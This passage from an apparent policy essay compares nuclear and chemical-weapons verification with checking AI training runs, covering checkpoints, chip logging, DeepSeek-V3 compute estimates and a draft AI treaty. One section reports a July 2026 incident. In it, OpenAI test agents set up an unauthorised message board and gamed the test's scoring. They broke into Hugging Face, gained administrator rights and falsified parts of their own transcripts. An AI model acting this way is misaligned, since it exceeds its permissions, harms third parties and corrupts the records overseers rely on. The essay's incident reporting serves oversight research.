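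The team inferred that attacks of this kind required orders from the highest military levels, but it would not say who had given them because its evidence on the chain of command still fell short of the standard. It sounded more confident about the attacks themselves than the standard required, calling its conclusions "the only ones that could reasonably be reached". It also stated that it had no authority to find Syria noncompliant, which was a matter for governments.

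In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used at Ltamenah and the places where it had made and kept them. Syria did not do so. A second report, on a 2018 chlorine attack at Saraqib, came out on 12 April 2021. On 21 April the Convention's members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, the first time they had done this to any member. The decision rested partly on investigators' conclusions about the attacks and partly on the missed deadline, which Syria could hardly deny.

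Access to Syria has improved since Assad's fall, but in a report on another attack, the OPCW (2026) states that its investigators considered the former authorities' positions and could not obtain "any concrete information" to support them.

### Russia's objections

Truthdig's *Syria's Alleged Sarin-Gas Attack*, an opinion article sympathetic to Russia's position, sets out why Russia rejected the Khan Shaykhun report. Russia objected that the fact-finding mission had inspected neither the town nor Shayrat, the air base from which the attack supposedly came. It also objected that both team leaders were British, and Britain was among Assad's accusers. Finally, it argued that Turkish officials could have interfered with the specimens, which came from victims who had reached Turkey, a country that backed the opposition.

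The OPCW could answer the first objection on the question it had to settle, which was whether sarin had been used. Syria had submitted material of its own and accepted that somebody had used sarin, so a visit could add little on that point. A site also loses evidential value with time, especially when nobody controls access to it. But this answer doesn't address who was responsible. Inspectors who reached the crater early might have recovered pieces of the weapon, and the lack of those pieces left room for rival accounts.

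The suspicion about Turkey is weaker, because the team took specimens itself and watched the autopsies. Tampering would have required someone to expose people to sarin. The leaders' nationality could have affected how they weighed testimony, but it is very unlikely to explain traces of nerve agent in a victim's blood.

Russia had also supplied evidence of this kind. When the OPCW investigated a mustard gas attack near Um Hosh, another place it could not visit, Russia handed over a mortar shell. The New Arab's *UN* reports that the shell carried traces of the agent. An investigator who accepts a shell from Russia has little reason in principle to refuse soil from the White Helmets. In both cases, it is sensible to ask what other evidence supports the item.

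Access would not necessarily have ended the dispute, because people can disagree about what samples mean even when the samples have been handled impeccably. At Douma in 2018, inspectors collected every environmental sample themselves while Syrian officials watched, according to the OPCW (2018), though the inspectors could not enter some apartments. Russia also rejected the OPCW's conclusions about Douma, as did two former OPCW inspectors.

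### Paragraph 19

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets the Board act without deciding what a state has done. Under paragraph 19, the Board may report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. Diversion here means using material for a forbidden purpose. Carlson argues that diversion covers undeclared material too, because the paragraph refers to all material "required to be safeguarded", whether or not the state has reported it.

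The governments that negotiated the text thought the IAEA would rarely be able to prove diversion. According to a history by American participants that Carlson cites, they wanted the Board to be able to act even without "a definitive finding of non-compliance". To protect states against trivial complaints, the text requires the Board to consider how much assurance inspections have provided and to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board. If the state ignores that opportunity, the Board has another reason to act.

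Paragraph 19 goes too far if read literally. In countries without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA concludes only that declared nuclear material is in peaceful use, not that all nuclear material is. If inability to verify were enough by itself, the Board could report dozens of states that nobody suspects. Carlson therefore wants real grounds for suspicion and holds that the Board cannot treat an unknown purpose as proof of diversion; in such cases, the evidence should make diversion more likely than not. But if the Board always had to meet that standard, paragraph 19 would be of little help in the cases it was written for.

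Carlson would treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. A state that blocks a special inspection, or ignores a demand the Board has called essential and urgent, has frustrated the agreement. The Board can then find it noncompliant without deciding whether it diverted anything. An AI agreement could similarly make failure to keep training records a violation, an option discussed in a later section.

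The Board used paragraph 19 against North Korea in April 1993, after the country refused a special inspection of two sites suspected of holding nuclear waste. The vote was 28 to 2 with 4 abstentions, a far larger majority than the Syrian resolution received. The Board used similar language about Iran in 2025. It didn't cite paragraph 19 in Syria's case, possibly because the paragraph is about nuclear material and the allegation concerned a reactor without fuel. In hindsight the paragraph would have fitted well, since Syria was hiding 73 tonnes of uranium.

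When the IAEA can't verify a state's compliance, the Board should ask who caused the problem before holding it against the state. Israel destroyed the building at Dair Alzour without first telling the IAEA what it suspected, and Amano's report criticised Israel for both withholding the information and attacking the site. Non-aligned governments asked Amano to assess how the bombing had affected the investigation and to explain why no satellite images of the site were available for the six weeks after it. Those questions were fair, but they don't excuse Syria for burying the wreckage or withholding the building's plans.

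### What a refusal can show

Innocent states refuse inspections too. They have missile designs, codes and commercial processes to protect, and some object to being accused. A government may also want its enemies to think it has something to hide. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Saddam Hussein had maintained some doubt about whether Iraq had them in order to deter Iran.

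The odds calculation used earlier for leads also works for refusals. If 90% of states in breach and 30% of innocent states would refuse a visit, a refusal is three times as likely from a state in breach. It would raise the 9% probability in the earlier example to about 23%.

Suppose the verifier offers managed access, which protects the state's secrets. If only 5% of innocent states would still refuse, while guilty ones refuse as often as before, the ratio rises to 18 and the probability to about 65%. A verifier can therefore make a refusal more informative by first removing the innocent reasons for it. The percentages are invented, and 65% is still well below the 95% required for a finding in the earlier example. But it is above the balance of probabilities and would justify a special inspection.

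The offer must be one that an innocent state could accept. A state with a damaged reactor may have good safety reasons to keep people out for a while, but the standard agreement then requires it to promptly work out an alternative with the IAEA. Carlson reserves the term "refusal of cooperation" for states that make no good-faith effort to find one. Syria did badly by that test over Dair Alzour, because it turned down document reviews and protected visits as well as open inspection.

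A state's agreement to a visit is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems if the state has had time to clear the site. Syria gave inspectors free access to Dair Alzour in June 2008, eight months after it had levelled the ground.

Syria was also evasive in a second case that ran alongside the first, but there it eventually granted access and the IAEA gave it the benefit of the doubt. Inspectors had found unexplained uranium particles at a small research reactor in Damascus. Syria offered two explanations that the IAEA's samples did not support, and then admitted to unreported experiments. In early 2010 it refused an inspection of the reactor, partly on the grounds that key staff were busy with IAEA Board meetings. Heinonen thought the refusal "a golden ticket" for the Board, but the IAEA's legal adviser would not call it a violation. In April 2011 Syria let inspectors visit the plant at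 Homs that had produced the uranium. The IAEA then judged Syria's account "not inconsistent" with its own results and returned the matter to routine inspection. Findlay explains that the IAEA uses this phrase when it has too little information to confirm a statement but no credible information against it.

### What acceptance cost

Each way of working around the missing evidence gave opponents something to object to. The OPCW accepted material that third parties had handled, and Russia disputed the chain of custody. The IAEA called its conclusion "very likely", and governments that might have abstained anyway could cite that wording. Charging a state with failing to cooperate, as the IAEA Board did with Iran in 2025, leaves the original suspicion unresolved, and the state can present itself as the victim of a dispute over paperwork.

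Votes measure this loss only roughly, since alliances influence them as much as evidence does. Still, the 2011 resolution, which concerned a probable reactor, received only 17 votes, while the Board's decision to terminate it on 9 September 2026 was unanimous, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe* reports. Inspectors had by then seen the fuel rods. The decision was also easier because the Board was closing a case against a fallen government whose successor wanted the facts to come out.

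## What an AI training run leaves behind, on site and in public

Inspectors in Syria could still examine fuel rods almost 19 years after Israel bombed the reactor they were meant for. A finished AI training run leaves less durable evidence on site, mostly files, paperwork and people's memories, and the developer can delete most of the files. An investigator who arrives a year later may learn more about the run from public sources than from the site.

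### What remains and who holds it

The lifetimes in the table are rough, because they depend more on storage policy than on technology.

| What remains | Who holds it | How long it tends to last | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final model weights | The developer, and anyone with a copy | Indefinitely once released; otherwise until the owner deletes them | The model's size and abilities, but not the training compute |
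| Saved intermediate copies | The developer | Often weeks or months | With the data and settings, whether the declared run produced the model |
| Training data | The developer; some of it is also on the public web | Months to years | What the model could have learned from, and roughly how much compute one pass through it needs |
| Job logs | The developer or a cloud company | Weeks to years | Which chips were working, when and for whom |
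| Power and billing records | Utilities, landlords, cloud companies and chip sellers | Usually years, for tax and accounting | That a building had computing capacity and used it, but not for what |
| Staff who know | The people themselves, including those who have left | Years, with fading detail | Whether there were runs that nobody declared |

The saved intermediate copies, which developers call checkpoints, are the most informative records and among the most likely to disappear. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, discussed below, has 671 billion weights. At two bytes each, one copy takes up about 1.3 terabytes, and the extra values needed to resume training take up several times more. A thousand copies of the weights alone would fill more than a petabyte. Developers therefore have an innocent reason to delete nearly all of their checkpoints, and a verifier can infer little from their absence.

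Laws that require records may not require them to be kept for long. According to *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires certain documentation to be kept for ten years, but logs for a minimum of only six months. Those logs cover a finished system in use, not its training.

Power and billing records are harder for a developer to remove because other companies hold them, but they are less specific. A meter can show that a building drew several megawatts for two months. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that training would be difficult to tell from other work by power consumption alone when a state is trying to hide the difference.

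Staff may be the only source of information about a training run whose files are gone. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list whistleblower programmes and interviews among six possible layers of verification, and note that these programmes and interviews need no new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

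### Whether chips keep a trace

A used AI chip retains no known trace of past training comparable to the uranium particles that inspectors wipe from walls. During training, the weights sit in fast memory beside the processor. That memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the next job overwrites it.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for verifying rules on training, starts from this gap. It would add logging to a chip's firmware, its built-in control software, so that the chip keeps a record for inspectors. The on-chip layer that Baker and colleagues describe likewise depends on security features that log activity. Neither proposal relies on reading past work from the silicon of an ordinary chip.

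Heavy use ages chips, and some data-centre chips keep a permanent count of memory errors. An inspector might therefore learn that a supposedly unused chip had been used heavily, but not what it had been used for. The storage drives next to the chips can retain parts of deleted files until new data overwrites them, although encryption makes these fragments useless to anyone without the key. Shavit points out that most attacks on a chip's security also cause physical damage that would be very hard to hide from a later inspection. This would help only if the chip had a logging system.

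Released model weights are a more surprising exception, because they can retain a trace of the type of chip used to create them. Analysts used such traces in November 2026 in a dispute over Chinese models.

### Checking a run against its record

Shavit's design links chips to training records ("training transcripts"). At random moments, about once every ten days in the worked example, the firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. It stores a hash of that copy, a short code that in practice no other data would produce. Inspectors later pick chips at random and read the hashes. The developer must supply a training transcript that accounts for each hash.

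Inspectors could check only a sample of chips, because a large run uses many chips and they need to find only one of them. Shavit assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, and a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. Catching such a run within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspections rises in proportion to the world's stock of chips and falls as the runs of concern get larger. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023 may lack the necessary security features.

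Once the developer has supplied a record, the verifier has to test it, because developers can falsify records. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, instead have the verifier re-run selected segments. It loads one checkpoint, trains on the data that the record lists for the next segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two will not match exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The test therefore measures the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved:

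error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the two checkpoints, Ŵᵢ is the verifier's own result, and the double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. A segment passes if the error is below an agreed limit.

Re-running a few segments can be enough. If a share q of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false one is about 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. If a tenth are false, 22 segments give a 90% chance and 44 give 99%. If only one in a hundred is false, a 90% chance takes about 230. The method therefore suits a limit on compute, where a violation large enough to matter would make much of the record false. It would be poor at finding a handful of forbidden documents in the data.

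Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes less compute and can cover every segment. Language models do slightly better on text they have just trained on, and the advantage fades as training continues. A checkpoint should therefore do unusually well on a sample of the data that the record lists immediately before it. In experiments with small language models, the checks added as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. They do not claim that the methods are provably robust.

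Recent work has made training records easier to produce, though mostly for developers who want to be believed. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method in which the trainer's software writes a signed chain of entries, one for each update of the weights, with a compact fingerprint of the model and a hash of the data. Replaying occasional updates shows whether the entries are true. The chain can show either that a given text was used or that it was not. For a model with 2 billion weights, keeping the chain made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory, though DeepSeek-V3 is more than 300 times larger. The practical version also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter a protected program running on the trainer's own machines. That assumption may be reasonable for researchers who want others to trust their results, but it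 is harder to justify for a state.

*SciCheck* (2026) proposes a way to keep storage needs small. After each pass through the data, the developer publishes a single hash covering all the checkpoints from that pass. A later random draw selects the segments the verifier will re-run, and the developer keeps those and deletes the rest. However, a verifier who becomes suspicious a year later has only the segments selected in the draw.

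*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that signs hashes of the data, settings and model during training, so that anybody can detect later changes. So far it handles only image and table data. *OVIG* (2026) explains why stronger checks remain difficult. Training software optimised for speed rarely gives exactly the same result twice, and mathematical proofs that a computation was correct still take too much computation for routine use on large models. One system that Liu and Sharma cite took just under a second to prove each update for a model with 10 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a current model.

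All of these methods require preparation. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) draws the same distinction for checking that a developer has removed the influence of particular data from a model. Evidence arranged before or during training can be strong, but someone has to anticipate the need for it. Anyone who starts afterwards must rely on the finished model's behavior, and the developer controls access to that.

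Even an authentic record covers only one run, so a verifier would have to account for the rest of the computing time to rule out other runs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data that enters or leaves a cluster of chips, which would provide raw evidence of what the cluster did. Scher and Thiergart would have the verifier re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and they call building one "a tall order". In 2024 they estimated that logging weights on chips was one to five years away.

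### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

Outsiders have already used retained records to reconstruct a complicated series of AI activities, though not a training run. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI to find out what had happened.

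METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and on a copy of an unauthorised message board with over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators worked out from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also identify the agent that started the board and trace how a project to fool the test's scoring system grew into a break-in.

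The investigators had two records of the same events, so they could estimate how much was missing. OpenAI had at first given them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had sent them. The agents in the dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but many of their transcripts had gaps, so the transcripts covered only a little over 90% of it.

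The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. More than 7% of the transcripts contained passages the agents had falsified, although every case METR found was small and obvious. By 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over computers that ran the software behind the board. OpenAI copied the board the next day, so METR could not rule out that the agents had altered it. Reading the transcripts took so long that METR had AI agents do much of it, and the investigators sometimes caught those agents' mistakes only later.

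A verifier of training runs could use the same cross-check, for instance by comparing job logs with power readings. But METR had an unusually helpful host. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data. It also set the dates they could look at, chose how to search for the transcripts, and could redact the report. A government under suspicion might use that kind of control to limit what inspectors learn. In late July, just before the investigators arrived at OpenAI, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

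### Traces outside the developer's control

Some evidence of a training run is held by people the developer cannot tell to delete it. Technical papers are the richest source because they often give the model's size, the amount of data and the type of chip, and many copies remain available. But developers write them voluntarily, and a developer hiding a forbidden run will leave it out. Job advertisements and staff profiles reveal less, though they may show that a company is hiring people who can run very large clusters, and may give a verifier names for interviews.

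Archived satellite images can show when a data centre was built, as well as its cooling equipment and power supply. A suspected state cannot remove these images from a foreign company's archive. However, they show nothing about the computation inside, and may not even show that the building is unusual. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported using for V3 would need only a few megawatts, including their servers and cooling, which is no more than many factories use.

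Chip sales leave records with suppliers. In January 2026 the chairman of the US House committee on China, John Moolenaar, cited records showing that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), the help was with using Nvidia's H800 chips efficiently. Outsiders thus learned something about how DeepSeek developed its models from a foreign supplier's files, without entering DeepSeek's offices.

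Estimates of smuggled chips are much less precise. *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that about two million advanced chips reached China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes to hide their destination. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures the flow in electrical power and puts it at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If each chip needs one to two kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that would be 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. SemiAnalysis gives its figure as a minimum and the two estimates may cover different periods, so they do not contradict each other. But the uncertainty is large enough that it could include the chips for hundreds of large runs.

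Counts of Nvidia chips will also miss a growing share of the total. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company wants to train more on domestic chips and expected Huawei to start delivering some as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

### DeepSeek-V3: a consistent account

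DeepSeek-V3 shows how far outsiders can check a training run from public information. DeepSeek released the model's weights, and its technical report (DeepSeek, 2024) gives the model's size, the amount of training data and the chip hours. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Pre-training, the main training stage, covered 14.8 trillion tokens.

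A standard approximation is that training takes six operations per active weight per token. About two are used to run the model on the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights.

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million hours of H800 time for pre-training, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Over those 9.6 billion chip-seconds, each chip would have averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) assumes a version of the H800 that can reach 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, in which case DeepSeek used about 23% of the chips' capacity. If the chips were a faster version that can reach around 2 × 10¹⁵, it would have used 17%.

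Both percentages are plausible for a model of this design, which has to send a lot of data between chips. A result of 150% would have meant that DeepSeek's account was impossible. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated the cost, and thought that the low utilisation, if anything, made the run look expensive.

The calculation shows that DeepSeek's figures agree with one another, but not that each is true. Outsiders can count the weights, which DeepSeek published, but not the tokens or the chip hours. If both were double the reported figures, the calculated utilisation would be the same, but the compute would be 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The reported hours set a ceiling on the compute, because even at full capacity the slower chips could have performed only about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in that time.

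DeepSeek-V3's abilities don't establish how much compute its training used either. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B took around twice as much compute as V3 and did significantly worse on tests, because DeepSeek had better methods. An analyst who estimated V3's compute by comparing its performance with Llama's would have guessed far too high.

A true account of V3 would also reveal nothing about other runs. The same 2,048 chips could have completed six runs of that size within a year. With the 50,000 chips that some reports attributed to DeepSeek, the company could in principle have done the pre-training more than 160 times in a year. DeepSeek stated that its cost figure, about $5.6 million at an assumed $2 per chip hour, left out earlier research and experiments. heise online's *DeepSeek* reports SemiAnalysis's view that this figure was probably a small part of the total bill. Both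 numbers could be right, although many people treated the total bill as evidence that DeepSeek had lied about the run.

### Disputes over DeepSeek's later chips

The argument then moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which succeeded Hopper and which the United States does not allow the company to sell to China. Unnamed sources told The Information that smugglers had installed Blackwell chips in countries where the sale was legal, then dismantled and shipped them to DeepSeek. Nvidia called the idea "farfetched" and said it had seen nothing to substantiate it, according to *DeepSeek accused of using smuggled Nvidia chips*.

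In February 2026 a senior American official went further, saying that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of this before the release, but would not say how the government knew, as Arab News reported. Like the intelligence about Dair Alzour, the claim gave a verifier a possible location to investigate, but no evidence that could be tested from outside.

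Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, released on 12 November 2026, describes how Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed weights that Chinese companies had published. Developers fill a new model with starting values before training begins, and faint traces of those values survive in the finished weights. DePue recovered these traces and searched for the chips and settings that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3, the group confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips.

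The analysis identifies the hardware that created the starting values, and creating them is a tiny part of the work. Unemployment Labs therefore says that the result supports, but does not prove, the inference that Blackwell chips also did the training. According to the Ukrainian article, the chips might also have been in a data centre outside China, in which case the companies might not have broken any export law. The traces also don't show how many chips a company used or for how long, so they would do little directly to help verify a compute limit.

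Unlike leaks and intelligence, they can be checked by anyone who downloads the same weights and repeats the analysis, so it doesn't matter whether DePue has a motive. If a verifier's own staff repeated it, the result would be close to verifier-collected evidence, even though the file is public. A government that wanted to dispute the match could also run the test itself. The method may not work for long, since developers now know about the traces, and it cannot be applied to unreleased models.

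### Which evidence lasts longer

In nuclear verification, the strongest evidence is usually on site, and public information helps inspectors find it. For a finished training run that nobody arranged to record, the strongest evidence may be off site. After two years, the developer will have used the chips for other work and may have deleted the checkpoints and logs. The published paper, the released weights, the chip seller's invoices and archived satellite images will probably still exist.

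Baker and colleagues seem to disagree, because they treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to their six layers. But they describe a system that states would build in advance, with logging chips, sensors or trained interviewers. In such a system, an authenticated training record would be much better evidence than a published paper. Most of that equipment does not exist today, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

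Public traces last longer than the alternatives, but they are not always strong enough to support a finding of noncompliance. They are most useful when they contradict a declaration. If a state declared a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and the developer's own paper implied 3 × 10²⁴, the verifier would have a precise question, and the developer would find it hard to disown the paper. Showing that no other run took place is the least suitable use for them. They also favour secretive developers and states. A military laboratory that publishes nothing may leave only invoices and a building, in which case a former employee could tell the verifier more than all the public sources.

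### What counts as one run

These comparisons assume that everybody agrees on where a training run begins and ends, which can be difficult to settle. For example, DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training favours the better ones. Epoch AI estimates that the first stage of this training took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch had to guess how many questions DeepSeek used at each step, and halving that number would halve the estimate. A second stage may have used about as much compute.

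R1's training would be small as a separate run, but together with V3's pre-training it would total about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a threshold of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, DeepSeek would have broken the rule only if the two stages were counted together. Developers can go on training a model for years, with new data and long pauses, so every developer near a threshold would face the question of which stages to count together.

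Distillation makes the boundary harder to draw. A student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model, often with far less compute than the teacher needed. DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to improve V3 and built the released R1 on V3, so neither model simply came before the other. The student's compute total doesn't include the compute that went into the teacher, which may belong to someone else. The American official who accused DeepSeek of using Blackwell chips also said that its new model had probably learned from models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Particle News' *US says DeepSeek trained new AI on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips*. If that is true, much of the computing behind the model's abilities was done in another country, which would presumably have declared it as its own.

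Developers can also spread a run over several data centres, each too small to attract attention. Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban on large runs would push violators to do this, and that a verifier might then have to monitor sites with perhaps as few as 5,000 chips each. They would rather track chips than look for secret buildings. They also suggest limiting how much data can flow between small groups of chips, so that the chips can run models for users but can't efficiently train a model together.

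Counting chip hours avoids some of the argument over definitions. The verifier asks whether there was enough unexplained computing time for a forbidden run, rather than whether one took place. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. Over 90 days it has 21.6 million chip hours, and the verifier confirms what happened in 20 million of them. At the rate DeepSeek reported for V3, the remaining 1.6 million hours would be enough for about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is well below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but five data centres with the same gap would together reach it.

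## Writing the steps into an AI agreement

As of December 2026, no treaty sets out the steps for turning a lead about AI training into a finding. The nearest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue on AI safety that came out of the US-China summit in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that concerns over access and verification make such talks vulnerable. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, proposed that the two presidents issue a joint statement after a meeting in September. Such a statement would fall far short of an agreement with inspectors and deadlines.

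In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches the two countries could take, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They expect that arrangements acceptable to both sides will need more research and testing. The steps exist only in proposals and, in part, in the EU's AI Act, which is a domestic law.

### A draft agreement with deadlines

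Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that fears human extinction if anyone builds AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. Their November 2025 draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used. States would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP before it started. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. They concede that governments don't yet have the political will for this.

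Article XI of the draft covers how states raise questions. A state with a concern notifies the suspected state, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long.

Article X allows challenge inspections based on "credible information about dangerous AI activities". It excludes no type of source, so a news report or a satellite image could be enough. The suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours of a request. No state would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year, which is a generous number by historical standards. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. This and other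 disagreements remained, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

During the 24 hours, officials from another state may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave. This would help if someone tried to drive the chips away, but not if someone inside the building deleted logs.

The voting rule is a bigger weakness. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. The AI agreement's Council also decides whether a state has violated the agreement, presumably by consensus. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, can find a state noncompliant over that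 state's objection.

Smaller countries would have no vote and would face an inspection whenever the United States and China agreed on one. At declared sites, a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, so each country could stop the other's runs in that range. But neither could inspect the other's undeclared sites without permission.

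### Force without a finding

In the draft's last step, Article XII lets a state take "Protective Actions" when there is "credible evidence" that somebody is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes. The state doesn't need a prior finding, an inspection, a Council vote or anyone's consent, including the accused state's.

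The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but if the United States or China had carried it out, that country could presumably veto any criticism. The acting state must also publish a statement of its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, but the statement doesn't have to include the evidence.

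A definition in Article II widens the trigger by presuming that unauthorised AI development above the limits aims at superintelligence. Credible evidence of an unauthorised training run a third the size of DeepSeek-V3's would therefore fall under Article XII, even if the model was a translation tool.

Scher and colleagues answer that no treaty can stop a state from defending itself, and that an explicit article deters violators and lets the text set limits. They chose deadlines of hours and days, hoping that states would wait for a ruling. Israel bombed Dair Alzour without any such article. But the draft also has the other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured strike or treat it as a provocation, which would make striking less risky.

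The formula used earlier for letters and findings shows why leaving "credible evidence" undefined is dangerous. A mistaken strike may start a war. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone could still judge wrongly holding back to be 50 times worse, which would put its threshold for striking at about a 2% chance of a violation, the same as for the letter. The more seriously governments take the danger, the weaker the evidence on which they could justify an attack. An agreement could set a minimum standard of evidence, for instance by requiring two independent sources and letting the other parties examine at least one.

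### Responses short of a finding

Most evidence will be worrying enough to need a response but won't be strong enough to support a finding of noncompliance. Baker and colleagues list five responses, from least to most severe.

1. The verifier asks for clarification. Studies of arms control recommend a standing commission of experts for this.
2. It investigates the suspicious organisation, building or staff more intensively, for example by interviewing more people or re-running more of the declared work. Because this is a burden, developers have a reason to keep their records in order.
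3. With the state's cooperation, it uses methods that are normally off limits. More people may examine the records, starting with the developer's own employees and possibly ending with the verifier reading the code.
4. In an extreme case, it demands that the state switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.
5. The enforcing states impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability.

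Switching off the chips has no close equivalent in the nuclear cases, but it suits AI because it immediately stops a violation at a declared site. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, pausing 50,000 chips would cost $2.4 million a day. A rival might be able to inflict that cost by planting one convincing story, so a pause should require better evidence than a letter does.

Partial penalties are meant for a state that commits many ambiguous violations in the hope that none will be proven. Suppose a verifier has ten such cases, each with a 50% chance of being a real breach, and acts only on cases that are at least 95% certain. It would do nothing, although if the cases were independent, the chance that all ten were innocent would be less than one in a thousand. Imposing a partial penalty in each case would address this, but about half of the penalties would punish innocent conduct.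 Judging the ten cases together would be fairer, provided that they were independent.

Baker and colleagues treat open-source information as a supplement for two reasons. On its own, it can't complete any of the main verification tasks, such as showing that there are no hidden data centres, and a determined state could evade it. For example, a state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater. But the state might have to hire one of the few companies experienced in this work, whose employees could reveal the project. Satellites can be useful even if they never photograph the data centre, because hiding it from them adds potential informants.

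Public signs that somebody is using a forbidden model, such as sudden scientific or military progress, may appear too late. They could also have an ordinary explanation or result from the use of a legal model.

### The EU's AI Act in 2026

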